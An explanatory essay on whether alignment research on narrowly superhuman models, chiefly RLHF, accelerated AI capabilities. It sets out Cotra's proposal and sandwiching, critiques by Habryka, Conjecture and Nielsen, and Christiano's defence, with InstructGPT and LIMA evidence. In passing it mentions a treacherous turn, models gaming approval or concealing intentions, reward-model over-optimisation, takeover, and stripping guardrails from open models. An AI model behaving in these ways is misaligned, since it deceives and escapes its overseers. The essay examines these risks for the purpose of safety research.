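# Whether aligning narrowly superhuman models mainly speeds up AI capabilities

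## Cotra's proposal and her answers to the objection

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Many of its researchers worry most about future systems that will be more capable than the people supervising them, and for years they had no such systems to practise on. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that large language models had changed this. A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before, had been trained on more text about some subjects than many of its users would ever read. Cotra called such models narrowly superhuman, meaning that they had the potential to outperform some group of humans at a particular task, though not at everything. She proposed that safety researchers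 train these models to be as helpful as possible.

The obvious objection is that AI companies want helpful models too. Safety researchers add little if the companies would do this work anyway, and may bring dangerous AI closer if they do it sooner or better than the companies would. A capabilities externality is progress in what AI can do, or growth in AI investment, that comes as a side effect of safety research. How much it matters depends on the work's counterfactual effect, which is the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it. Cotra anticipated this objection and answered it in the proposal.

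### GPT-3 and health advice

Cotra's main example was a sick person looking for advice. GPT-3's training text included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and her intuition was that the model could give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. Its answers to some wordings of the request gave some support to this intuition. But when asked a plain question, GPT-3 often responded like a random internet user, because it had been trained only to continue internet text. Cotra compared this to an improv game.

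So the model was capable of better answers than users could get from it. Closing that gap is difficult when the trainers know less about medicine than the training text contained. They cannot write the ideal answer for the model to copy, and they may not recognise it if the model produces it.

Some very strong systems don't pose this difficulty. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human, but the only training signal it needs is whether it won or lost each game. Most of what people want from an assistant, including health advice, summaries and stories, has no such clear result. Cotra called these tasks "fuzzy" and wanted researchers to work on them because supervising a future system more capable than any human would pose the same difficulty on a larger scale.

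She expected researchers to learn from the practice which judges to hire, how to question them, and how to combine their verdicts. She also thought that society would cope better with advanced AI if it already had trustworthy assistants for research and policy, and that the work might produce a lasting solution to alignment or test one that theorists had proposed. She attributed between a third and three quarters of the total value to this last possibility, though it was also the benefit she was least able to promise. She acknowledged that her sample projects did not target what alignment researchers call the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during training and turns on its overseers later.

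### How human feedback trains a model

Cotra's proposal centred on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues had popularised in 2017. The closest she could find to a finished example was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues on a team Christiano led at OpenAI.

The team worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to imitate examples of good answers. A model trained only this way is unlikely to get better than its examples, so the team also needed human judgements. They paid workers to choose the better of two summaries of a post, and collected about 65,000 of these comparisons.

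The comparisons then trained a second network, the reward model. It takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number, r. The team assumed that the probability of a person preferring summary A to summary B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices the workers made.

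The last step is reinforcement learning. The summarizing model writes summaries of posts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the summarizing model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Nobody has to read the summaries at this stage, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a great deal of training.

The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a process that pushes hard enough on an approximation will find its mistakes. When the team let the optimization run too far, the summaries turned repetitive, odd and sometimes offensive while their scores kept climbing. The remedy was a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with. In place of r alone, the summarizing model earned

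r − β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to a summary, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much the drift costs. A summary that the starting model would almost never have written needs a much higher score to be worth producing.

After this training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit writers' own in 61 percent of comparisons. A model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning managed 43 percent. An alignment researcher can read this as evidence that human judgement can help a model outperform human examples, and a company can read it as a way to get more from a small model than from a large one. Both readings are correct, and most of the later dispute arises because the same result supports both.

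Cotra considered the study the easier version of the work she wanted. The summaries were better than those one group of people had written, but the paid workers could almost always judge them. Much of the gain came from training those workers, checking the quality of their work and asking them easier questions.

### What counts, and sandwiching

Cotra gave some rules of thumb for distinguishing her kind of project from similar ones. Researchers should fine-tune an existing large model, preferably one well above a billion parameters, because the model they start with should visibly fail to use what it learned in training. They should not make the model bigger. By her account, training GPT-4 would not count, because it increases what models could do in principle without narrowing the gap in the health example. The work should also involve human feedback, because a task that needs none is probably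 not fuzzy enough. She thought self-driving cars mostly failed this test, because simple measures like the distance to other cars capture much of what matters in driving.

Her last rule was that the model should end up useful enough to become a product with some further design and engineering. She reasoned that if nobody would want the result, the alignment problem was probably not a hard one. This rule brings her proposal closest to the objection, because under it commercial promise is a sign that a safety project has chosen its task well.

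Sandwiching, as Cotra called it, is the part of her proposal that looks least like product work. It tests whether people who know less than a model about a task can, with help, train it as well as experts could. The model sits between two groups of humans, one less capable at the task and one more capable. In her coding example, researchers first fine-tune a model to write short functions using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. Then they start again and try to reach the same performance with people who cannot code. These people might use other models to explain technical terms, or might split the problem into pieces small enough to judge. The researchers compare the result with the experts' version to see how far the novices fell short.

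In the discussion under her post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the second round must not use the experts or any data from them, and said she should have stressed this more. Otherwise the exercise proves nothing about the case she cares about, where a model is better than every human and there are no experts to rely on. Sandwiching is practice for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models on work that the supervisors cannot easily judge unaided. Researchers began running sandwiching experiments in 2022.

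Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, criticized even this part in a comment on a draft, saying that Cotra was "asking for a capability solution and praying it will be more alignable". Getting a model to perform better than its supervisors' knowledge allows is an improvement in performance. But he also thought the work could be used to test whether a method produces a system that does not fool easily fooled people, while there are still harder-to-fool people who can verify the answer. Cotra replied that this was the appeal, since it is very easy to tell whether anyone has made progress.

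### The resemblance to profit-seeking

Cotra wrote that her proposal sounds like something a person interested only in profit would be excited about, and that people might be drawn to it for the wrong reasons. She agreed that it overlaps with profit-driven work but identified three differences between the two.

One difference is that a company can often get better results most cheaply by training a bigger model, which Cotra's researchers are not allowed to do. Another is that a company looks for the easiest task that pays, ideally one where matching human examples is enough, while her researchers look for hard problems. Sandwiching deliberately makes the job harder by excluding the best available judges. She also expected companies to rely on hard-coded behaviour and product-specific tricks, and to care little whether a technique would still work on a model a hundred times larger.

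The point about difficulty has held up best because it depends on how the experiment works rather than on a forecast of what companies will do. Companies have little obvious business reason to train a coding model with people who cannot code when engineers are available. The point about generality has held up less well. By 2023 the leading developers were all using RLHF, one of the most general training techniques, to prepare language models for release. A company that sells one model for thousands of purposes wants a training method that works across all of them.

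The rule against scaling separates this research from scaling, but it does little to address how one affects the other, since a researcher who never enlarges a model can still make enlarging models more profitable for somebody else. The effects also depend on who takes up the proposal and in what form. Cotra reported that alignment researchers who worked mainly with large neural networks liked it most, and that they also tended to favour "no holds barred" versions. Those versions keep the part that companies want, because they simply aim to make a model helpful, without bothering much with sandwiching.

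### Whether companies would have done it anyway

Someone could accept that the work is good for safety but still think it wastes a safety researcher's time if companies will do it anyway. Cotra replied with rough figures. She wrote that most commercial money in AI went into either narrow applications with a lot of hand-coding, such as self-driving cars, or scaling up large general models. Projects built on human demonstrations and feedback got perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year at the high end, while other alignment research got tens of millions. By these estimates, human feedback got more money than the rest of alignment, but no more than about ten times as much. She also suspected that very few commercial projects, if any, were trying to go beyond what human judges could evaluate.

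Cotra gave Stiennon and colleagues' paper as an example. Christiano had led the work because he was worried about long-term risk. She guessed that without him, a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would probably have taken another year or so to appear. Yudkowsky, who disputed many other points in the draft, wrote that he strongly agreed with this whole section of it.

Cotra also thought it mattered who did the work. Someone in touch with alignment theorists might keep asking questions about superhuman systems for a whole career, but an engineer tuning Facebook's newsfeed with human feedback probably wouldn't. A field with almost nobody in it has no mentors or people to hire, so the next few people to join can be more valuable to it than the first.

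The estimate of a year is a guess from someone who knew the people involved. If Christiano's team did bring a good human-feedback paper forward by a year, then safety researchers made a real difference, as Cotra wanted to show, but they also sped up a technique that OpenAI went on to use in InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Someone who thinks the technique would have arrived at the same time anyway can dismiss the harm, but then has to dismiss most of the benefit too. One could avoid this by arguing that safety researchers change what kind of work happens more than they change when it happens. Cotra claimed something like this for sandwiching, but it is much harder to claim for plain RLHF.

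### The hundred-to-one argument

The objection Cotra treated as most contentious was that investors might learn from impressive results that models have valuable abilities nobody had noticed, and then pay for larger and more dangerous models. The resulting harm could outweigh the research's safety benefits.

Cotra answered that AI as a whole was receiving tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly a hundred times as much as the kind of alignment work she had in mind. If the figures were $20 billion and $200 million, an extra $20 million would increase spending on that alignment work by 10 percent. To increase overall AI spending by 10 percent, the same $20 million would have to attract another $2 billion, or $100 for every dollar spent. If each dollar attracted $5, which would already be a striking effect, overall AI spending would rise by $100 million, or half of one percent.

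She thought a hundredfold effect was possible but unlikely, because it is hard to get that much leverage on purpose, investors were already excited, and AI companies were already trying to excite them more. Safety researchers would partly replace people who would have done similar work for profit. Some money might even move from making models larger to making existing ones helpful.

The arithmetic is correct, but a break-even point of a hundred to one assumes that growing the alignment work by 1 percent does as much good as growing AI spending by 1 percent does harm. That assumption can't be checked from the dollar figures. If the harm is ten times the good, break-even falls to $10 of AI spending per dollar of alignment work. The threshold also rises as the field gets smaller. If the alignment work had been worth only $2 million a year, each dollar could have attracted nearly $10,000 of AI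 spending before failing the test. A threshold that high is reasonable if the first few million dollars in a field are enormously valuable, but otherwise it lets almost any work in a small field pass.

A bigger gap is that Cotra's argument covers money but not methods. A published training method can make every existing model more useful without attracting any new investors. A commenter on her post, crediting the idea to Justin Shovelain, raised a related point: alignment researchers' work might be closer to the path to human-level AI than ordinary commercial research, so a dollar spent on it would do more to advance capabilities. Cotra was sceptical. She expected alignment work to advance capabilities less, on average, than work aimed at capabilities, and she distrusted the idea that her own community's projects were better than everyone else's at both alignment and capabilities. Her view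 is sensible as a claim about averages, but RLHF may have been an exception.

Cotra's argument that safety researchers would displace people doing the work for profit is also in tension with her reply on neglect, in which she said that hardly any commercial projects of this kind existed. If few people were doing the work for profit, there were few to displace. Both claims can hold if many companies were about to start doing it, and she did expect commercial work of this sort to grow. But then the case for safety researchers doing the work themselves depends on the short period before those companies start.

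Cotra conceded that exciting demonstrations are much more likely to spur investment than written arguments are, and that this research could produce such demonstrations. She thought the case for caution was stronger here than for publicly discussing timelines, which are estimates of when AI will be powerful enough to transform or endanger the world. The concern made her somewhat less enthusiastic about the research, largely, she said, out of deference to people who worried about it more than she did.

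Cotra was not fully convinced that speeding up AI was bad on balance, because the effect of timing depends in complicated ways on who is in power and what the world is like when transformative AI arrives. This doubt underlay her answers, and many of her critics did not share it. A reader who is sure that faster is worse has reason to give her conclusion less weight.

### Her later views

By July 2022 Cotra had become more pessimistic about using human feedback alone. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she considered a company that trains one powerful network on a wide range of difficult tasks using human feedback. She saw this as the most straightforward route to transformative AI, and argued that without specific countermeasures it would probably end with AI taking over.

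Readers asked her in the comments why safety researchers had worked on RLHF at all, if that was where it led. She answered that human feedback was better than training on fully automated rewards and hoping that helpfulness would emerge, so it had seemed good to move the culture of AI labs towards it. More ambitious methods also tend to build on human feedback, such as debate, where models argue against each other before a human judge. Researchers need a decent version of human feedback as a baseline to tell whether those methods are an improvement. But she now thought that safety-focused people should not spend much more time refining pure human feedback, for instance by making it work with fewer human judgements.

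That is narrower than her position in 2021, when she wrote that more projects like the summarization study would still be fairly valuable if sandwiching proved too ambitious for the models of the time. Asked whether she had given up on sandwiching as well, she said she was still fairly optimistic about it as a way to test carefully built versions of debate and similar schemes. She dropped the part of the programme that companies had by then taken up.

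Her recent writing treats the speed of AI progress as a danger in itself. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she called for early warning systems, transparency requirements for AI companies and a plan to use AI labour on the problems that AI creates. She has since joined METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed a METR investigation that she had not worked on. She reported that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the pace was holding. She called this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

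This is very different in tone from her doubt in 2021 about whether faster AI was bad at all. It does not settle whether she was wrong then, because speeding up AI by a year when the best example of such work was a model that summarized Reddit posts may do much less harm than doing so when models are speeding up AI research itself.

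## The arguments that the work was harmful, redundant or worth its cost

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. Critics of Cotra's kind of work had mostly been predicting harm until then, and now they could cite a product. In January 2023 Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF, and many of the arguments since have been replies to it.

### Opening a market

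Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, answered that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers could not stop them saying controversial things. Supervised fine-tuning might have helped, but he thought writing enough good dialogues would have been much more painful and given developers less control. He considered RLHF roughly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had set Microsoft and Google racing each other. He worried about the number of companies now competing as well as the lost time. He expected regulation to be much harder to pass with two such large companies committed to AI, and thought both were less careful than the labs that had been leading.

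Habryka also did not believe that other companies had been about to find RLHF themselves. He said that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, not counting Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which helps his case.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than the original GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training ChatGPT only on good dialogues.

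A separate complaint is that RLHF hides problems. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one participant said that any AI company could now train away visible misbehaviour without fixing the causes, making obvious failures less likely to surface. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise cover the same faults with cruder fixes. This is a fair answer for researchers, but a weaker one for the public and politicians, who see only the models that companies release.

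### Whether small accelerations compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, disputed Christiano's claim that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. It argued that markets find good ideas promptly only when many well-informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they felt little commercial pressure. The paper's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a language model, supposedly knew the technique long before the labs adopted it. Christiano doubted this story and thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

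Conjecture also argued that even a small gain does great damage if it comes early, because progress feeds on itself. It drew two exponential curves, one starting slightly above the other and reaching the level of a lethal AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected in the replies to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that an exponential doesn't behave like this. Suppose capability grows in proportion to its current level:

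C(t) = C₀ e^(kt)

A discovery that multiplies capability by m changes this to

m C₀ e^(kt) = C₀ e^(k(t + ln m / k))

which is the old curve moved earlier by ln m / k. The shift never grows. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that adds 10 percent brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the milestone is one year away or twenty. The vertical gap between the curves does widen, which is why the graph looks alarming. But the date of a catastrophe moves only by the time that everyone else would have needed to make the same gain. Shah pointed out that the "small" increase on the graph was as much progress as the whole field would make in at least a third of the time remaining.

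Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that a discovery worth $2 billion of extra investment today would be worth far more after ten years of growth at 20 percent a year. The $2 billion would grow to about $12 billion, but all the other investment growing at that rate would also be about six times larger.

Shah's result holds for any growth curve, exponential or not, where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. It fails if a discovery also changes how hard people work afterwards, as ChatGPT did in Habryka's account. If ChatGPT brought Google into a race that it would otherwise have joined much later, the growth rate went up, and the time lost keeps increasing. So the compounding argument adds little to the case against RLHF unless there was a lasting change in effort.

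Conjecture had another reason for caution, which Shah's objection does not refute. It argued that people will easily find justifications for capabilities work because it brings money, papers and prestige, and that a single group can act on a bad justification without asking anybody. It therefore wanted overwhelming evidence before a safety researcher advanced capabilities on purpose. In Shah's experience, the incentives among alignment researchers ran the other way, including social pressure to work on safety and discomfort at contributing to something that could end humanity.

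### Safety that companies already pay for

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that alignment work can hasten catastrophe even when it succeeds. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the main danger from superintelligent AI is the power it would give to whoever uses it, whether or not the AI escapes human control. Such an AI might make it easy to find a cheap and terrible technology, such as an engineered virus. An aligned system would refuse to help a doomsday cult make one, but militaries and others will build systems with different rules, and people can remove guardrails cheaply. As an example, Nielsen cites a study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

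Nielsen argues that the market pays for alignment because companies need their models to behave acceptably to sell them. The market does not pay for better governance or for society's defences against dangerous technologies, and he expects these to fall behind. His example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards superintelligence. In a June 2025 postscript, he advised people who care about safety to avoid work that the market pays for, which mostly rules out alignment. He also feared that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely.

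Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, replied that if one superintelligent system is going to dominate the world, aligning that system is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment is still only a means to safety, and that it is always likely to be well supplied.

His two main claims are hard to hold together at full strength. If the market will always supply enough alignment researchers, one more or one fewer hardly changes the pace of AI progress. A ready supply of researchers supports the complaint that talent is being wasted, but the work could do serious harm only if the market would not have replaced the people doing it. The best candidates for such people are Christiano's team between 2017 and 2020, before companies much wanted what they were making.

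### Choosing research with fewer side effects

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had proposed a less drastic remedy in 2022, under the name Pragmatic AI Safety. They advised researchers to choose problems where progress on safety does not also advance general capabilities, and to measure the effect on both instead of trusting their intuition. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, so a researcher can make apparent progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But if that trend held, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88 percent at noticing unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that raise this score more than the trend predicts.

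Learning from human preferences did badly by this standard. People prefer smarter models' answers, so a system that learns which summaries people like also learns to summarize well. They recommended teaching models about human values such as wellbeing, impartiality and keeping promises, which involve much less knowledge of how to do tasks in general. This is nearly the opposite of Cotra's rule that the finished model should be close to a useful product.

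Christiano thought that following such advice would lose far more safety than it gained. Work that makes models more reliable or more honest in practice also makes them more valuable, so a strict version of the rule would exclude a great deal. He put numbers on the comparison in the replies to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*:

harm / benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which he put at 1 to 10 percent. B is how much those researchers advance capabilities as a fraction of how much they would if they were trying to, which he guessed was 10 percent. C is the ratio of the harm from a month of capabilities progress to the benefit from a month of safety progress, which he set at 10. Multiplying the three puts the harm at 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. Further corrections lowered his own estimate to about 1 percent.

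This improves on Cotra's hundred-to-one argument because C makes explicit an exchange rate that she left implicit. Christiano thought most of the disagreement was about B. Others in the safety community seemed to him to put it nearer 100 percent, or 1,000 percent for good alignment work. At 1,000 percent, the harm is between one and ten times the benefit. RLHF's critics are in effect saying that RLHF had a very high B, and an average over the whole field cannot disprove that. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could override his general presumption, but thought few critics had looked at the details realistically.

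### Leaving it to the product teams

Some people doubted the value of the work without thinking it did much harm. In the 2022 LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested an argument somebody might make, but hadn't thought about it enough to believe it. The argument was that big AI companies would obviously train their models on human feedback (RLHF), because their products would embarrass them otherwise, and that people worry about AI risk because they expect this training not to be enough. On this view, safety researchers should leave RLHF to the companies and spend their own limited time on the ways it is likely to fail, such as a model learning to win approval instead of doing what people want.

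Another participant answered that product teams would eventually run into those failures, and that it would be good if research on them already existed by then. The sceptic found this sensible but doubted that the effect was large. Christiano replied that companies were adopting RLHF faster than they otherwise would have, and that many people in the labs understood the remaining problems better as a result.

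The two sides also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from current models. Human feedback may well teach a chatbot to be more honest about the faults of a product it is selling, but the same feedback could teach a system that plans strategically to conceal its intentions better. If the failures that matter appear only in strategic systems, safety researchers who practice RLHF on weaker models learn little that product teams would not also learn. By July 2022, Cotra herself had come close to the view that the work was redundant.

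The commenter later put the worry more harshly, saying that safety researchers who develop RLHF help companies reach the market sooner and free their staff to work on other capabilities. If so, the work would be harmful as well as redundant, but the harm would be at most the labour it saved the companies plus whatever they gained by reaching the market sooner.

### Christiano's case for the work

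Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough. When he began, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. So they took little interest in the deeper problem of what to do when humans cannot judge the outputs well. A proposal to fix the failures of RLHF will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail.

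Like Cotra, Christiano saw it as a component of more ambitious methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge another AI's work. Both methods still require a model to learn from an overseer whose judgements are expensive. He also thought that an alignment community that avoided everything useful would have little engineering experience when it tried to implement its own ideas. This was part of his quarrel with Yudkowsky, who often dismissed plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought some of those plans seemed not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges.

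He thought the work did only a little harm, and guessed that it sped up AI by a few days. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, that other fixes could deal with many of the obvious faults, and that the more the method mattered commercially, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He did not think all RLHF research was good for safety, and he wanted researchers to show that a project addressed an important failure.

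Under questioning, Christiano conceded that most attempts to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into easier parts, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and waited for other people to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

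He also said that the stronger charge against safety-minded people was their part in training language models. Some had worked on GPT-3 expecting it to be a big advance in capabilities, so any acceleration from it was not a side effect of safety research. But Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, later recalled that the scaling work took place within the safety team that Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI, because its members thought forecasting AI trends would make people take the team and its concerns seriously. Amodei agreed. According to a second-hand report, OpenAI also scaled up language models partly to apply RLHF to them. If that is right, the stronger charge applies in part to the RLHF programme too.

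### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seemed, because he thought it would have created a capability overhang, a gap between what existing AI systems could do and what people were getting from them. People would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* distinguishes several reasons for thinking that fast progress is safer, and Christiano drew on all of them. Fast progress might make later progress smoother, make it slower, or bring researchers sooner to the period just before dangerous AI, when safety work is most useful.

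His example was an advance that makes AI look a year better today. It might bring powerful AI forward by only six months, because increasing computing power, training new researchers and building products also take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If time near the end is worth twice as much, because researchers then have risky systems to study and society is paying attention, the loss and the gain are equal. On this basis he thought that faster progress had been good on balance until around GPT-3 and was probably bad by 2023. He did most of his own RLHF work before that change, but ChatGPT came after it.

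Nate Soares's *a note about differential technological development* (2022) gives a reason to value early time more highly. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished research that many people can do at once from research in which each idea depends on the one before. In his toy model, alignment needs 25 years of the sequential kind and powerful AI is 26 years away. Losing two years would then leave too little time to finish, however many researchers joined at the end. Christiano disagreed that alignment was especially sequential and thought Soares had offered no real evidence for it.

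Conjecture objected that nobody can close an overhang without in practice discovering new capabilities, and that nobody knows in advance which ones will be safe. Another commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early doesn't lead to extra spending or discoveries. ChatGPT does not fit the spending condition well. More recent critics add that AI's success has led companies to produce more chips and even to build and restart nuclear power plants, so early progress also creates the hardware that later progress will use. The argument is most plausible for a method that developers could quickly add to models they already have, as Christiano said they could with RLHF.

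### "It would have happened anyway"

The claim that RLHF would have been developed anyway is not enough to defend the work, because if it is true, the work did less good as well as less harm. A defender has to use the same assumption when estimating both. Habryka complained that people who defended RLHF to him before ChatGPT had said that it might well not happen without them.

It also matters who would have done the work instead. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help commercialize AI. A community can't excuse itself by pointing to replacements who are its own members, because even if each of them would have been replaced by another, together they still did the work.

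Christiano replied that doing the work sooner and differently still matters. His team developed RLHF before it was commercially important, which let researchers start on the next problem. He also wanted to steer people towards a clean, flexible method and away from a hack that gave them no way to change what a model is rewarded for.

An invented example shows when this succeeds. Safety researchers publish a method in year 0 that a company would otherwise have found in year 4. Until year 3 the models are too weak to sell even with the method, so the early discovery brings products forward by one year. If safety researchers can build on it immediately, they gain four years. For each group,

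time gained = date others would have found the method − date the group can first use it

or zero if the result is negative. The reply works here because safety researchers can use the method long before companies can.

If the follow-up research needs larger models, which arrive halfway through year 3, products still gain a year, but safety research gains only six months. Christiano's concession about debate and decomposition is a reason to think the real case is closer to this one.

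The reply can still hold if safety researchers do the work differently from how companies would have done it. Suppose that, without them, a company would have shipped a crude substitute in year 3 that sold just as well but was useless for studying harder problems. The better method then gets no product to market sooner, and the researchers keep whatever head start they had. Christiano believes that imitation and other fixes would have served companies nearly as well as RLHF, which would put RLHF close to this case. If Habryka is right that companies had no adequate substitute, they gained a year too.

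## How much feedback training sped up AI

OpenAI published much of the evidence on whether companies had an adequate substitute for RLHF and how much RLHF improved the models. Both are partly questions of fact. Estimates of how much time the world lost are guesses, and the main ones range from a few days to nearly four months.

### What RLHF added

OpenAI's alignment team brought RLHF to paying customers with InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. To train them, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The team used good answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gave the reward model 36 pairwise comparisons to learn from. Most of the prompts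 came from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

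This training took little computing power. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and the RLHF version took 60, or about 1.6 percent of the original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, so this alignment work also advanced capabilities as a side effect.

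But after RLHF the models scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in recovered most of the loss, though the models still scored lower on translation and two reading tests. So customers could prefer a model that was no better, or slightly worse, at tasks with a definite right answer.

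In one example from the InstructGPT paper, a user asked what a list in a short program was for. InstructGPT explained it, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 gave multiple-choice options in the example, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts. Users who knew how to ask, or who asked several times, could already get much of InstructGPT's benefit from GPT-3.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that RLHF changed usefulness more than ability. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability at exams came mainly from its original training. These tests suited the untuned model, because each prompt included worked answers to similar questions and left little doubt about what to do. They would not detect a gain on long tasks, where misreading the instructions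 once can waste all the work that follows.

Christiano's claim that RLHF did not add directly dangerous kinds of capability therefore holds up fairly well for the models of 2022 and 2023. But it doesn't address Habryka's argument, which was about sales and investment. An investor trying a chatbot notices whether it answers the question, and has no reason to care whether the untuned model could have answered it too.

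### Whether something else would have served

The InstructGPT results give limited support to Christiano's view that imitating good dialogues would have served ChatGPT nearly as well. Supervised fine-tuning alone clearly improved on GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had well-chosen examples in its prompt. But contractors preferred the full RLHF model to the supervised one about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Those collections consisted largely of tasks a program can grade, such as classification, while most customers wanted writing or ideas.

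Participants in the 2023 discussion looked for a cleaner comparison in two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest difference. Another participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in dialogue, then tried ChatGPT on its first day and quickly felt it was much better.

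Neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI warned that models with different names might have different training data, so the newer model could have been better for other reasons. OpenAI had also used human feedback to train the older model, which learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human judgements, and it doesn't show how well a company would have done without collecting any.

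*LIMA* (May 2023) gives stronger evidence for Christiano. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. They took most of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wrote 200 themselves. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4's in 43 percent.

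Those figures count ties in LIMA's favour. The systems also began from different base models, so some of LIMA's success may be due to Meta's original training. Zhou and colleagues knew by then what a popular assistant sounded like, which made it easier to choose a thousand good examples than it would have been in 2020.

Preference votes can also mislead. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version got many answers wrong, but evaluators still preferred it, apparently for its style. This weakens LIMA as evidence that a thousand examples are enough to make a model good at its work. It matters less for Christiano's argument, because he and Habryka were debating what made ChatGPT popular, and style contributes to popularity. The same caution applies to InstructGPT's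 win rates.

Habryka cared more about whether a company could keep its chatbot from embarrassing it. LIMA was weak here, responding safely to only 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, and to 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. But its training set included just 13 safety examples, so a company willing to write thousands might have done much better. One participant in the 2023 discussion guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones.

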